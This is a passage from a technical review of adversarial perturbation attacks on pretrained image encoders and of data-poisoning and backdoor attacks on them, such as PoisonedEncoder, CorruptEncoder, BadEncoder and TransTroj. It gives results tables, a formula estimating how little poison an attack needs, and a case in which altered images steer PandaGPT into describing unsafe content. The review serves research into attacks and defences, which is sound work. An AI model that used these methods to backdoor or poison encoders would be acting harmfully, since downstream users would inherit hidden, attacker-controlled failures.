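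Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari note that their flip condition ignores the true label, so it also counts cases where the new prediction corrects an earlier mistake. To exclude these, they kept only sentences that FinBERT had classified correctly. An image attack likewise requires checking that the model classified the original photograph correctly, and someone also has to look at the altered one.

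## Experiments that change the image and leave the encoder alone

The margin condition sets how close an altered image's embedding must come to the reference embedding. Researchers have to test whether changes too slight to notice can bring it that close, because the answer depends on the encoder.

### Copying another picture's representation

Early attacks on image classifiers adjusted pixels until the network gave a wrong label. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2015), Sabour, Cao and colleagues instead changed a source image slightly until a chosen hidden layer's output resembled its output for a target image of a different class. The attack needs a target image and a choice of layer, but no target label, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

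To see how the later layers represented the altered images, Sabour and colleagues reconstructed pictures from those layers' outputs. The reconstructions resembled the target images, even though the changes to the source images were imperceptible. The attack had therefore copied much more than the target's label.

In an encoder made from a classifier, the embedding is the output of a hidden layer, so Sabour and colleagues were already changing embeddings in 2015. But they attacked complete classifiers, whose labels were already fixed, while later attacks have to work on heads that someone else trains afterwards.

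### Pushing an embedding away

In an untargeted attack, the attacker moves an image's embedding away from its starting point, without using a reference image, and counts any wrong label as a success. Ban and Dong's attack in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) does this by raising the activations in an encoder's early layers. Zhou, Hu and colleagues object in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) that this attack relies heavily on the pretraining data, and they propose AdvEncoder instead.

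AdvEncoder adds the same pattern to every image. One version spreads a faint pattern over the whole image, changing no colour value by more than 10/255. The other places a visible patch, covering 3% of the image, in the bottom right corner. The attacker learns the pattern from an unrelated collection of images, without access to the pretraining data or the downstream task.

Zhou and colleagues found that pushing an image's embedding a long way may only move the image around within its own class. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari found signs of the same problem in their calculations for reworded sentences. Zhou and colleagues therefore reward changes to the image's fine texture as well as embedding distance, because classifiers depend heavily on texture.

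The AdvEncoder experiments covered 14 pretraining methods and four downstream tasks, including traffic sign recognition. Averaged over the tasks and the attacker's image collections, the faint pattern's success rate ranged across pretraining methods from 61% to 88% for encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 and from 67% to 83% for those pretrained on ImageNet. The patch's success rate ranged from 78% to 94% for CIFAR-10 encoders and from 91% to 95% for ImageNet encoders. In a comparison on six encoders, the faint pattern averaged 56%, while three versions of Ban and Dong's attack averaged 32% to 42%. The gap was small for SimCLR, where the best of those versions reached 54% and the faint pattern 56%.

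Many of the results on ten-class tasks are close to 90%, and the way the altered images cluster explains why. In the plots by Zhou and colleagues, these images form a single cluster, away from all the natural ones. If the head gives the whole cluster one label, which the attacker cannot choose, that label is wrong for nine images in ten.

In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) attacked much larger encoders, with up to 1.1 billion weights, and computed a separate change for each photograph. Their attack minimises the cosine similarity between the altered image's embedding and the original's. They first subtracted the average embedding, because some encoders' embeddings all lie to one side of the origin, which makes the raw cosines uninformative. They also defined a targeted version but tested only the untargeted one.

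For most tests, they set the strength of the change to 40 decibels on a standard scale of image quality, or a typical change of about 2.5 levels per colour value on a scale from 0 to 255. They saved the altered images as ordinary image files before testing them, so the attack had to work after the colour values were rounded.

The table gives their results for a small DINOv2 encoder with two heads. One head classifies the image, and the other marks which pixels belong to which object (segmentation).

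| Change to the image | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| JPEG compression at quality 50 | 95.8 | 81.2 |
| Attack on the classification head | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Attack on the segmentation head | 40.6 | 9.2 |
| Pushing the CLS token away | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Pushing the patch vectors away | 0.1 | 11.6 |

The attack on the patch vectors uses neither head, yet it damages each task almost as much as the attack designed for that task. The attack on the segmentation head, by contrast, leaves 40.6% of classifications correct. The JPEG result confirms that resistance to ordinary damage is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker.

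Performance also fell sharply on other tasks. On the hard version of the Oxford landmark test, a larger DINOv2 encoder's retrieval score fell from 53.1 to 1.3. CLIP's accuracy at matching photographs to class names fell from 56% to 0.03%. Pulfer and colleagues also attacked PaliGemma, a model that describes pictures, using only its SigLIP image encoder and not its much larger language model. A standard score for its captions fell from 131 to 16. After the attack, PaliGemma described a photograph of three dogs sniffing the ground near a fire hydrant as a cat eating a dead mouse on a table.

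An attacker who only wants to disable a system would be satisfied with that caption. One who wants a particular answer needs a reference.

### Captions and sounds as references

The reference can also be text, because CLIP places pictures and captions in the same embedding space. The encoders ImageBind and AudioCLIP add sounds to that kind of shared space. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) changed a picture or a recording to maximize the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of a text they had chosen.

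Their main test used 100 ImageNet photographs, each with a random target class. The classifier was zero-shot, meaning it gives each picture the class whose caption is most similar to it, without training a head. With embeddings of length 1, this is a linear head whose weights are the caption embeddings.

| Maximum change per colour value | Similarity to target caption, ImageBind | Success, ImageBind | Similarity to target caption, AudioCLIP | Success, AudioCLIP |
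|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0% | 0.07 | 1% |
| 1/255 | 0.57 | 93% | 0.36 | 90% |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 | 100% |
| 16/255 | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 | 100% |

Unaltered photographs have an average similarity of only 0.29 to their correct captions in ImageBind, and 0.14 in AudioCLIP. These similarities are low because images and captions tend to occupy different parts of the embedding space. With a change of one level on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, the attack makes a photograph about twice as similar to a false caption as unaltered photographs normally are to their correct captions.

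The attack doesn't need high similarity, because the target caption only has to be more similar to the image than the other captions are. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues stopped the attack on ImageBind as soon as the classifier output the target class. The success rate was 98%, with an average similarity of 0.26, slightly below that of natural pairs.

Generating a picture of the target class from an altered embedding requires higher similarity. At an average similarity of 0.26, a separate classifier's first choice was the target class for none of the pictures that the generator BindDiffusion produced from the altered embeddings. At 0.37, it was the target class for 38% of them. The figure rose to 64% when Zhang and colleagues used the encoder's weights and a limit of 16/255. From unaltered photographs, the generator produced a picture of the right class only 42% of the time. The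 separate classifier, which doesn't use ImageBind, still gave 77% of the altered photographs themselves their original label, compared with 85% before the attack.

The attack also works on sounds. ImageBind never trained on pairs of sounds and texts, but it learned to relate each to images, which also made sounds and texts comparable. The researchers could still move recordings to any text label they chose, with 100% success under a moderate limit on how much each recording changed. ImageBind was already a weak classifier of these recordings, labelling only 23% of them correctly when they were unaltered.

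Zhang and colleagues altered thermal images of street scenes so that their embeddings moved closer to that of the text "A criminal with a gun". They then asked PandaGPT, a language model that takes ImageBind embeddings as input, to describe the images. About two thirds of its answers described something unsafe (the paper gives both 64% and 68%), while none of its answers about the original images did. Because PandaGPT works poorly with ImageBind's thermal embeddings, the researchers had to use the encoder for ordinary photographs instead.

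### One reference image for every photograph

The zero-shot classifiers in these tests come with the encoder. Lei and colleagues, who published their attack in May 2026, tested heads trained on labelled photographs, as in the cat-and-dog software.

The ten encoders come from a public library, share the ResNet-18 architecture and were trained on CIFAR-10. The paper calls all ten self-supervised, but one of them, SupCon (supervised contrastive learning), uses labels. The main experiments use a single reference image. The attacker trains a generator network that takes an image and outputs the change to make to it. The generator's loss is twice the distance between the altered image's embedding and the reference image's embedding, plus the distance between the altered image and the original.

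Lei and colleagues tested every combination of three collections for the attacker's and the victim's photographs: CIFAR-10, STL10 (another ten-class set) and ANIMALS10 (ten kinds of animal). The table shows the targeted success rate, averaged over the ten encoders.

| Attacker's photographs | Victim's task: CIFAR-10 | Victim's task: STL10 | Victim's task: ANIMALS10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 93% | 61% |
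| STL10 | 99% | 95% | 89% |
| ANIMALS10 | 99% | 95% | 98% |

The attack success rates include images that already belonged to the target class. On CIFAR-10, a tenth of the altered images did, so about 10% were still classified correctly even when the attack succeeded on every image.

The success rate averaged 61% but varied widely between encoders. It was 21% for MoCo v3, 27% for MoCo v2+, 34% for BYOL, 97% for SimCLR and 98% for SupCon.

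The margin condition implies that a low success rate can mean that the altered images ended up far from the reference, that the reference is close to the head's boundary, or both.

There is good evidence that distance from the reference matters. When the attacker's photographs came from ANIMALS10 instead of CIFAR-10, the success rate on the ANIMALS10 task rose from 27% to almost 100% for MoCo v2+, and from 21% to 91% for MoCo v3. The encoder and the victim's task did not change, so the margin presumably didn't either. The generator must have brought the embeddings closer to the reference because it was trained on photographs from the same dataset as the task.

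When attacks on MoCo v2+ failed, the embeddings also often stopped where the head assigns a third label. With CIFAR-10 as the attacker's data, only 14% of the altered ANIMALS10 images kept their correct label, and 27% got the target class. At least 59% therefore got some other label, like the images in the previous section that the head labelled "wolf" on their way from "cat" to "dog". An untargeted attack, which needs only a wrong label, could count up to 86% of these images as successes, compared with 27% for the targeted attack.

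A second test, which has no trained head, shows the margin's role. It ranks stored photographs by their similarity to the altered one and checks whether the top ten belong to the target class. With the attacker's data from CIFAR-10 and the victim's from ANIMALS10, the success rate for MoCo v2+ was 99.9% in this test, against 27% with the trained head. For another encoder, W-MSE, the order was reversed, with 34% in the ranking and 54% with the head, so a more lenient top-ten score probably isn't the only reason the results differ. A head and a ranking divide the same space differently, so an embedding can be close enough to the reference for one and not for the other.

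Lei and colleagues report neither the remaining distances nor the margins, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the spread.

They also tested whether one fixed pattern, added to every photograph, could replace the generator. On seven of the encoders, with ANIMALS10 as the attacker's data, the pattern's average success rate was 35% on CIFAR-10, 76% on STL10 and 9% on ANIMALS10, while the generator scored above 99.9% on all three. This task is much harder than AdvEncoder's, because a fixed pattern would have to move embeddings from many different places to the same point, whereas AdvEncoder only needs to move them out of their own classes.

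The attack also works on encoders other than small convolutional networks. On a vision transformer pretrained on CIFAR-10, its average success rate ranged from 81% to 92%, depending on the attacker's photographs. On a version of CLIP, the average ranged from 89% to almost 100%, and the lowest of the nine individual results was 68%.

The main weakness of Lei and colleagues' paper is that it never gives a number for ε, the limit on how much a picture may change. Zhang and colleagues show how the success rate grows with the limit, so a reader can judge what 93% at 1/255 means. A success rate of 100% at an unknown limit is much less informative. Lei and colleagues do report that giving more weight to matching the embedding raised one encoder's result on ANIMALS10 from 98% to 100% but made the changes to the pictures noticeable.

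### The claim to be first

Lei and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first targeted attack on pretrained encoders. Taken literally, that is wrong, because Zhang and colleagues had already moved embeddings to arbitrary targets in 2023, on public encoders and without using the downstream tasks. Zhang and colleagues also describe work by Shayegani and others from the same year, in which large, visible changes aimed at CLIP's image embeddings affected downstream tasks. The idea of matching another image's internal representation goes back to Sabour and colleagues. Lei and colleagues cite none of these three papers.

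The 2015 experiments used classifiers with built-in labels, and the 2023 experiments used zero-shot classifiers. Lei and colleagues instead tested heads that users train on their own labelled photographs, on top of encoders that mostly learned from images alone. This is closer to how people use such encoders, and it exposes failures that a zero-shot test would miss, such as the 21% for MoCo v3. Their generator also handles new photographs without a separate optimisation for each one.

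### Reversing which pairs are similar

Some systems have no classes and only decide whether two inputs are similar enough to match. MarkMatch, for instance, checks whether the same person made two pen marks on ballots. It embeds both marks and outputs "same hand" if their similarity is above a threshold. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues attacked MarkMatch and several signature verification systems in *Beyond Decision Boundaries* (2026).

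Their attack is designed to lower the similarity between marks from the same hand and raise it between marks from different hands. As in Lei's attack, a generator trained on the victim's encoder alters the images, here changing each colour value by at most 16/255. The attack reduced MarkMatch's accuracy on 394 test pairs from 95.4% to 38.6%.

MarkMatch divides its cosines by 0.07 before using them. With that scaling undone, altering the marks lowered the average cosine for marks from the same hand from 0.70 to −0.17 and raised the average for marks from different hands from 0.04 to 0.23. A higher similarity, which had indicated the same hand on the unaltered marks, therefore indicated different hands on the altered ones.

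An accuracy below 50% is strong evidence here because about half of the pairs come from the same hand, so a system that gave every pair the same answer would still be right about half the time. A system that scores 38.6% must be wrong in a systematic way. Two of the three signature systems fell only to about 50%, from 100% and 97%, which could just mean that they had stopped distinguishing between pairs. The third fell from 98% to 32%.

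The generator processes one image at a time, with no information about the other image in the pair. It would therefore change two identical marks in the same way, and they would stay identical. The attack must be exaggerating the small differences between any two marks by the same person.

Zhao and colleagues altered both images in every pair. Someone who submits a forged signature usually can't alter the genuine one on file, so the results may overstate what an attacker could do. These encoders also serve a single purpose, unlike the reusable ones in the rest of this section, although the decision still depends on cosine similarity.

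### Encoders that the attacker doesn't have

In almost all the results so far, the attacker has an exact copy of the victim's encoder. An attacker without one can use a different encoder, called a surrogate, to make the altered images and hope that they transfer to the victim's encoder.

In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, transfer between zero-shot classifiers was nearly all or nothing. Pictures altered using a vision transformer version of CLIP succeeded 100% of the time on ImageBind, which is built on such a model, but at most 1% of the time on the ResNet-50 encoders, including AudioCLIP. Pictures altered using a ResNet version of CLIP succeeded 88% of the time on AudioCLIP and 0% on ImageBind. When the researchers optimised each picture on both versions of CLIP at once, it succeeded 100% of the time on ImageBind and 90% on AudioCLIP.

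The AudioCLIP figures come from a partly trained version that is still close to the original CLIP. The altered pictures did not transfer to the final version, whose developers had fine-tuned the encoder further on sounds and video.

Pulfer and colleagues found transfer less predictable. It was more likely between encoders of different sizes pretrained with the same method, but it often failed even then. Lei and colleagues report much higher rates on CIFAR-10. Images they altered using a SimCLR encoder succeeded against eight encoders from other methods 81% of the time on average, with individual rates from 20% to almost 100%. Their encoders share an architecture and pretraining data, which probably explains much of the difference.

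When the target is a fine-tuned encoder, the attacker has the original encoder it was tuned from, but studies disagree on whether attacks made with the original still work. The attack by Lei and colleagues, described in the previous section, mostly survived fine-tuning. Pulfer and colleagues measured how many attacked photographs a classifier still labelled correctly. For DINOv2, the share was 0.2% with the original encoder and 92.4% after full fine-tuning, so the attack had almost stopped working. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a few small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, the share was only 10.4%, so the attack still mostly worked. Two other encoders gave similar results.

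The most likely reason for the disagreement is that fine-tuning moved the embeddings by different amounts. Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, while Lei and colleagues used the much smaller STL10. The LoRA result and the failure on the final version of AudioCLIP both fit this explanation. But the two attacks also differ in strength and in what counts as success, so a direct test would have to run both on the same fine-tuned encoders.

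The only test on a commercial service in these papers used Titan, an Amazon embedding model whose weights are private. Zhang and colleagues built a zero-shot image classifier on Titan's embeddings and attacked it with 50 photographs. They reached the target class in 30% of cases by submitting modified pictures and observing the returned embeddings, and in 42% when they started from pictures already altered using public versions of CLIP.

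With 50 photographs, these rates correspond to 15 and 21 successes, and a gap of six could easily be due to chance. The attack also took about 20,000 queries per picture, which cost a little over a dollar at Amazon's prices. Titan returns the embedding itself, whereas a pet-photo service would return only a label, which gives an attacker far less information. The experiment shows that keeping an encoder private doesn't guarantee safety, but it didn't test any customer's product.

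These attacks would be easier for an attacker who could find out which encoder a service uses. None of these papers measures how often that is possible, but their transfer results suggest an indirect way to do it. If pictures made on one encoder also fool the service, the service probably uses a related encoder. In the experiments with CLIP's relatives, a few pictures would have been enough to tell the transformer family from the ResNet family. They couldn't have distinguished ImageBind from the CLIP model it resembles, but an attacker wouldn't need to tell those two apart, because the same pictures fool both.

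Elsewhere the inference is weaker. The SimCLR images worked almost perfectly on encoders trained by quite different methods, so success doesn't show which method was used to train an encoder. In Pulfer's experiments, transfer often fails between closely related encoders, so failure doesn't rule out a family either.

Zhang and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to Titan. Of the pictures altered using CLIP, 3% fooled the classifier directly, and the others seemed to be better starting points than unaltered photographs. The researchers suggest that Titan may be partly based on CLIP, or that their attack also works on unrelated encoders. But 3% of 50 pictures is only one or two, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

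## Experiments that change the encoder through its training

An attacker who can influence an encoder's training doesn't need to alter the cat photograph. The attacker can add pictures to the pretraining data or change the weights of a finished encoder so that it gives the photograph a dog-like embedding. Every head built on that encoder then receives the dog-like embedding, and a person who inspects the photograph finds nothing wrong with it.

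### Two photographs in one picture

PoisonedEncoder, the attack by Liu and colleagues, exploits the random cropping that SimCLR uses to make positive pairs. It combines the chosen image and a reference image into one picture, side by side or one above the other. When SimCLR crops this picture twice, one crop may show mostly the chosen image and the other mostly the reference image. Training treats the two crops as a positive pair and makes their embeddings more similar. In the augmentation graph, the combined picture adds an edge between the two original images.

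Formally, the problem has two levels: the attacker chooses a set of pictures to maximise the average cosine between the chosen image and the reference images, but somebody else trains the encoder that determines this cosine on those pictures. Solving the problem directly would require the gradient of a whole training run on data the attacker has never seen. Joining the photographs avoids this calculation because the ordinary contrastive loss already rewards the desired similarity.

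Liu and colleagues pretrained small ResNet encoders on CIFAR-10 or Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs. The number of poisoned pictures was 1% of the pretraining set, or 500 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. Each poisoned picture joined the chosen image to one of 50 reference images. The table shows in how many of ten trials, each with one chosen image, the head predicted the target class.

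| Pretraining data | STL10 (objects) | Face masks (worn or not) | EuroSAT (satellite photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 7 | 10 | 4 |

Eight successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate between about 44% and 97%, so the differences between the tasks may be partly chance. The face-mask task has only two classes, so any wrong label counts as a success.

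The measured similarities support the proposed mechanism, since attacks that produced higher similarity also succeeded more often. For CIFAR-10 encoders and STL10 images, the average cosine similarity between the chosen image and the reference images was 0.18 without an attack and 0.69 with PoisonedEncoder, which succeeded in eight of ten trials. Two older poisoning attacks, which Liu and colleagues adapted for comparison, reached 0.26 and 0.46 and succeeded in one and five of ten trials, respectively.

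Pretraining without random cropping cut the attack's success rate to one in ten. This also fits the explanation, since the crops separate the cat from the dog. But an encoder trained this way is much worse overall, which could also explain the drop.

The poisoning is hard to detect from ordinary accuracy. On STL10, the head was right 71.8% of the time with a clean encoder and 71.5% with a poisoned one. Even for the chosen image's true class and for the target class, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

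The target class mattered much more. With nine trials per class, the attack succeeded every time for most of the ten STL10 classes, but only five times for "monkey" and once for "dog". Liu and colleagues attribute this to the head, which recognised 54% of real monkeys and 50% of real dogs, compared with an average of about 72% for the other classes. A dog-like embedding does little for the attacker if the head often gives dogs another label. This explains why "dog" was difficult, but not why the attack succeeded only once in nine trials when the head recognised half of real dogs.

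### How much poison one photograph needs

The experiments measure poison as a share of the pretraining set, but the positive-pair kernel suggests that a different quantity matters. The eigenfunction f that separates cats from dogs has values near 1 on cats and near −1 on dogs, and its eigenvalue λ is close to 1. To keep the calculation short, we treat all views of the chosen photograph as a single point x. Let C be the probability that a random positive pair joins x to another cat, which comes from natural photographs, and let Q be the probability that it joins x to a dog, which comes from poisoned pictures.

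The average of an eigenfunction after one step of the random walk is λ times its current value. With λ near 1, the value at x is therefore nearly the average over x's partners. Pairs that join x to itself don't affect this average, and one photograph hardly changes the values on all the other cats and dogs. This gives

f(x) = (C − Q) / (C + Q)

Without poison, f(x) is 1, the same as for any other cat. When Q equals C, it is 0, halfway between the two groups. It is −0.5 when Q is three times C, and −0.8 when Q is nine times C.

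The size of the pretraining set cancels, leaving only the ratio Q/C. Adding a million photographs of bridges lowers C and Q by the same factor, so the cat's embedding stays where it was. Adding a million photographs of similar cats raises C relative to Q, so the attacker needs more poison. If a collection grows evenly, the attacker must supply a constant share of it. Attacking a photograph that resembles few others should take much less poison.

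This matters for large encoders because poisoning one per cent of JFT's 300 million images would take three million pictures, which would be hard to publish unnoticed. If the attack's success depends on the ratio, a few hundred might be enough for an unusual photograph.

The experiments can't distinguish between the two, because the 500 poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10 and the 1,000 in Tiny-ImageNet each make up 1% of their dataset. Liu and colleagues also ran a larger test, pretraining on all of ImageNet with the same share of poison (about 12,800 pictures). The attack on the face-mask task succeeded in seven of ten trials. A direct test would keep the number of poisoned pictures fixed and add unrelated photographs.

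One result does fit the ratio. Liu and colleagues attacked all three tasks at once, with one chosen image in each. The attack worked about as well as it had on single tasks when each task had its own 1% of poison, but less well when the three tasks shared 1%. Pictures that contain one chosen image evidently do little to move the embedding of another.

Taken literally, however, the formula overestimates the effect of a small amount of poison. The chosen images came from the downstream datasets, so none were in the pretraining data, and very few training photographs would produce the same views. C is therefore close to zero, and by the formula a single poisoned picture should be enough. In the experiments, though, success rose with the amount of poison before levelling off. The likely reason is the inductive bias that Saunshi and colleagues describe. A network tends to give a new cat photograph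 a cat-like embedding even if training never linked it to other cats, and the poison has to overcome that tendency too.

### Planting a trigger through the pretraining data

PoisonedEncoder moves the embeddings of only those photographs that the attacker already has. To affect later photographs too, the attacker can replace the chosen image in the poisoned pictures with many different photographs that all carry the same trigger. Because these photographs share only the trigger, training links it to the reference images.

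Liu and colleagues tried this with a patch of random colours covering about a tenth of a small image. With 1% poison, the head labelled 96.5% of patched STL10 images "airplane", averaged over ten runs. About one in ten of the patched images did show an airplane.

In *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested the same method on larger and more varied photographs, and it worked less well. (This is not the Zhang of the ImageBind experiments.) They suspect that training partly links the trigger to the background of the reference photographs, such as the lawn behind the dog. Their own attack, CorruptEncoder, cuts out the dog and places it on an unrelated background with the trigger.

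They then calculated which arrangement makes it most likely that one random crop shows only the dog and the other shows the trigger without the dog. When they varied the size of the background, the success rate peaked at the size they had predicted. This is good evidence that the attack works because of such pairs of crops.

The pretraining set contained photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, plus 650 poisoned pictures (0.5% of the set) built from three reference images. The encoders were trained with MoCo v2, a contrastive method related to SimCLR, and the heads were linear. The first two tasks in the table each use 100 ImageNet classes, but only the first uses the classes seen in pretraining.

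| Downstream task | Accuracy, clean encoder (%) | Accuracy, CorruptEncoder (%) | Success, PoisonedEncoder (%) | Success, CorruptEncoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, same 100 classes | 69.3 | 69.6 | 76.7 | 96.2 |
| ImageNet, 100 other classes | 60.8 | 61.2 | 53.2 | 89.9 |
| Pet breeds | 55.8 | 56.9 | 45.8 | 72.1 |
| Flowers | 70.8 | 69.7 | 44.4 | 89.0 |

Without an attack, the heads assigned the target class to fewer than 2% of the images carrying the trigger. In another test, one poisoned encoder served three tasks that all included the target class, African hunting dog. The attack succeeded 89.9%, 92.7% and 90.4% of the time, and accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. The paper's headline claim of more than 90% success holds for some of these tasks, but the success rate on pet breeds was only 72%.

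An older attack, SSL-Backdoor, puts the trigger on photographs of the target class to link the two. Its success rate was only 1% to 14%, even with 650 reference images. Both crops of a dog photograph, for example, usually show the same dog, so the network can match them by the dog without learning anything about the trigger.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a multicoloured trigger worked better than a plain white or purple one, and they suggest this is because it is rarer in the pretraining data. In the formula for f(x), a rare pattern has a small C because few natural pairs link it to anything else.

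### The reference image's links to its own class

The formula assumed that poisoned pairs join the cat to dogs in general. In practice, they join it to a few reference images, which have to be linked to the other dogs in turn. Let R be the probability that a positive pair joins the reference images to other dogs. The value at the reference images is now an average too, partly of the other dogs and partly of the cat. Solving the two equations together gives the same formula as before, with Q replaced by

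QR / (Q + R)

This quantity is always smaller than R, so beyond some point adding more poison hardly helps. Suppose C and R are both 1 and Q is 9. Then f is 0.05 at the cat and −0.05 at the reference images. The attack has made their embeddings nearly identical, but it has also pulled the reference images halfway from the dogs towards the cats. If R is 4 instead, the values are −0.47 and −0.63, both clearly among the dogs.

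A stronger version of CorruptEncoder raises R by using some of the poisoned pictures to join the reference images to additional photographs of the target class. In the following table, the total number of poisoned pictures is always 650, the task is classifying pet breeds, and there are five additional photographs.

| Pictures that strengthen the link to the class | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 72.1 |
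| 130 | 93.6 |
| 260 | 94.3 |
| 390 | 88.4 |

The formula also predicts a maximum in the middle, because each picture used to raise R leaves one fewer for Q. The data are precise enough to test only that general shape.

Image-text pretraining gives similar evidence. An earlier attack by Carlini and Terzis adds images that contain the trigger, with captions that name the target class. The caption serves the same purpose as the reference image. Zhang and colleagues repeated this attack on 500,000 image-text pairs, with 0.1% of them poisoned. Its success rate was 94% for street signs and 96% for ski masks, but almost 0% for Rottweilers, Komondors (another dog breed) and lorikeets.

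The pretraining data contained few captioned pictures of those animals, so training had hardly linked their names to their appearance. In CorruptEncoder's version, half of the poisoned pairs combine a picture of the target animal with a caption that names it, so that training links the two. Its success rates for the same three animals were 57%, 61% and 89%.

### Changing the weights of a finished encoder

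An attacker who poisons pictures can influence the weights only through a training run that the attacker doesn't control. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) studies an attacker who can edit the weights directly, such as the encoder's developer or someone who republishes it.

The attacker trains the clean encoder further on unlabelled images to make three cosine similarities high. The first is between the embeddings of images carrying the trigger and the embedding of the reference image, which moves the triggered images' embeddings towards the reference image's. The second is between the reference image's new and old embeddings. Without this condition, training could move the reference image's embedding instead, and a head might no longer recognise the image. The third is between the new and old embeddings of ordinary images, so that the encoder stays useful and looks unchanged.

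Jia and colleagues removed each of the three parts in turn, using an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and "truck" in STL10 as the target class. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time with all three parts, 9.5% without the first and 59.2% without the second. Without the third, which is meant to preserve accuracy, it succeeded 9.1% of the time, and accuracy fell from 76% to 50%. The third part is therefore also necessary for the attack, because a head built on a damaged encoder misclassifies the reference image.

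The main tests used a single reference image. The trigger was a white square in the corner, covering about 10% of a small image or 5% of a large one. The table compares the trigger's effect on the clean and tampered encoders.

| Encoder | Task | Target class predicted, clean encoder (%) | Target class predicted, tampered encoder (%) | Accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR on CIFAR-10 | STL10 | 10.4 | 99.7 | 76.1, 76.2 |
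| SimCLR on CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 2.8 | 98.6 | 81.8, 82.3 |
| SimCLR on CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 37.5 | 99.1 | 58.5, 69.3 |
| Google's SimCLR on ImageNet | STL10 | 10.2 | 99.99 | 95.7, 95.7 |
| CLIP, trained head | STL10 | 10.0 | 99.8 | 97.1, 96.7 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | STL10 | 10.1 | 99.96 | 94.6, 92.8 |

The rates on the clean encoder show that the white square does little by itself. On STL10 they are close to 10%, the share of images that belong to the target class. The 37.5% for house numbers is high because the target, the digit 1, is the most common class.

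The tampered encoder also raised accuracy on house numbers by almost 11 points. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training improved the features for this noisy dataset. A user who compared the two encoders on that task would prefer the tampered one.

The attacker needs little data. Jia and colleagues tampered with CLIP, whose pretraining data is private, using the CIFAR-10 photographs. In another test they tampered with the CIFAR-10 encoder using only 10,000 photographs of food, and the attack still succeeded 98% of the time on STL10, 93% on traffic signs and 85% on house numbers.

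### Testing whether the embedding causes the prediction

Jia and colleagues measured the cosine between the reference image and each test image carrying the trigger. The whole distribution was much higher for the tampered encoder than for the clean one. They published the distributions as curves, without averages, so we can't compare them numerically with PoisonedEncoder's 0.69.

A second experiment tests more directly whether triggered images get the target class because they share the reference image's embedding. If so, the attack should fail whenever the head misclassifies the reference image. Jia and colleagues collected three photographs of trucks from the web and used each separately as the reference image. The attack success rate was 99.7% for the photograph that the head classified correctly, and 11.6% and 0.2% for the two that it misclassified.

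The lowest figure, 0.2%, is the most informative. About a tenth of the STL10 test images show trucks, so if the trigger had no effect, the head would have labelled roughly 10% of the images "truck". The trigger must therefore have made the head misclassify nearly all the real trucks. The tampering had successfully moved the images' embeddings, but to a region that the head assigned to some other class.

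With all three trucks as reference images, the success rate was 99.2%. Jia and colleagues conclude that one correctly classified reference image is enough, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a single set of three. Maximising the average cosine similarity to several fixed embeddings moves an image's embedding towards their average direction. A head could assign that direction to the wrong class even if it classifies one of the reference images correctly.

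### Triggers that survive fine-tuning

In BadEncoder, users freeze the encoder and train only the head. In *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), they instead fine-tune all the weights for 20 passes through their own data. BadEncoder's success rate with a tampered ResNet-18 was then 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 1.1% on CIFAR-100, but still 81% on pet breeds. With a vision transformer, it was at most 0.5% on each of six tasks. Nothing in fine-tuning preserves the encoder's response to white squares, because the users' photographs don't contain any.

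Wang and colleagues' own attack, TransTroj, is designed to make the embeddings of images carrying the trigger resemble those of real images of the target class, a property they call embedding indistinguishability. The attacker first searches, without changing the encoder, for a faint trigger pattern that makes an image's embedding resemble those of the target class. The pattern covers the whole image and changes no colour value by more than 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. The attacker then trains the encoder's weights to increase the resemblance, while keeping the embeddings of ordinary images close to their old values.

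The first stage is meant to keep the trigger working after fine-tuning. If the encoder represents the pattern as having something in common with real sunflowers, fine-tuning on sunflower photographs helps preserve its response to the pattern. The attack uses no poisoned pretraining data, so it has no poisoning rate. The attacker needs ten reference images and, in these experiments, 50,000 unlabelled photographs from ImageNet.

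On three encoders and six tasks, the attack's success rate after fine-tuning was between 91% and 100%. Accuracy usually stayed within a point of the clean encoder's, but on pet breeds it dropped about 3.5 points for two of the encoders. Using an ordinary patch as the trigger shows how much the first stage matters. For the target class "sunflower", the patch succeeded on 69%, 11% and 6% of images in three tasks, while the optimised pattern succeeded on 99% to 100%.

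The comparison doesn't include the trigger's effect on an untampered encoder, which Jia and colleagues do report. A pattern optimised against a clean encoder is already an attack of the kind described in the previous section, where the fixed pattern of Lei and colleagues had mixed success. Some of TransTroj's success may therefore come from the pattern alone. The attack would be no less dangerous, but the explanation of why it survives fine-tuning would change.

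TransTroj averages the embeddings of its ten reference images to get the reference embedding. When Wang and colleagues used single dog photographs instead, the attack with one photograph had a success rate of only 6.4%, because the head didn't recognise it as a dog. Two of BadEncoder's truck images failed in the same way, on different encoders and with a different kind of trigger.

### Triggers without a reference image

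In other attacks, the attacker makes up an output vector and trains the encoder to produce it for any input that carries the trigger. The attacker doesn't need images of a target class or have to guess the downstream task. According to Wang and colleagues, *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen and colleagues, 2021) and another attack, NeuBA, both use this approach.

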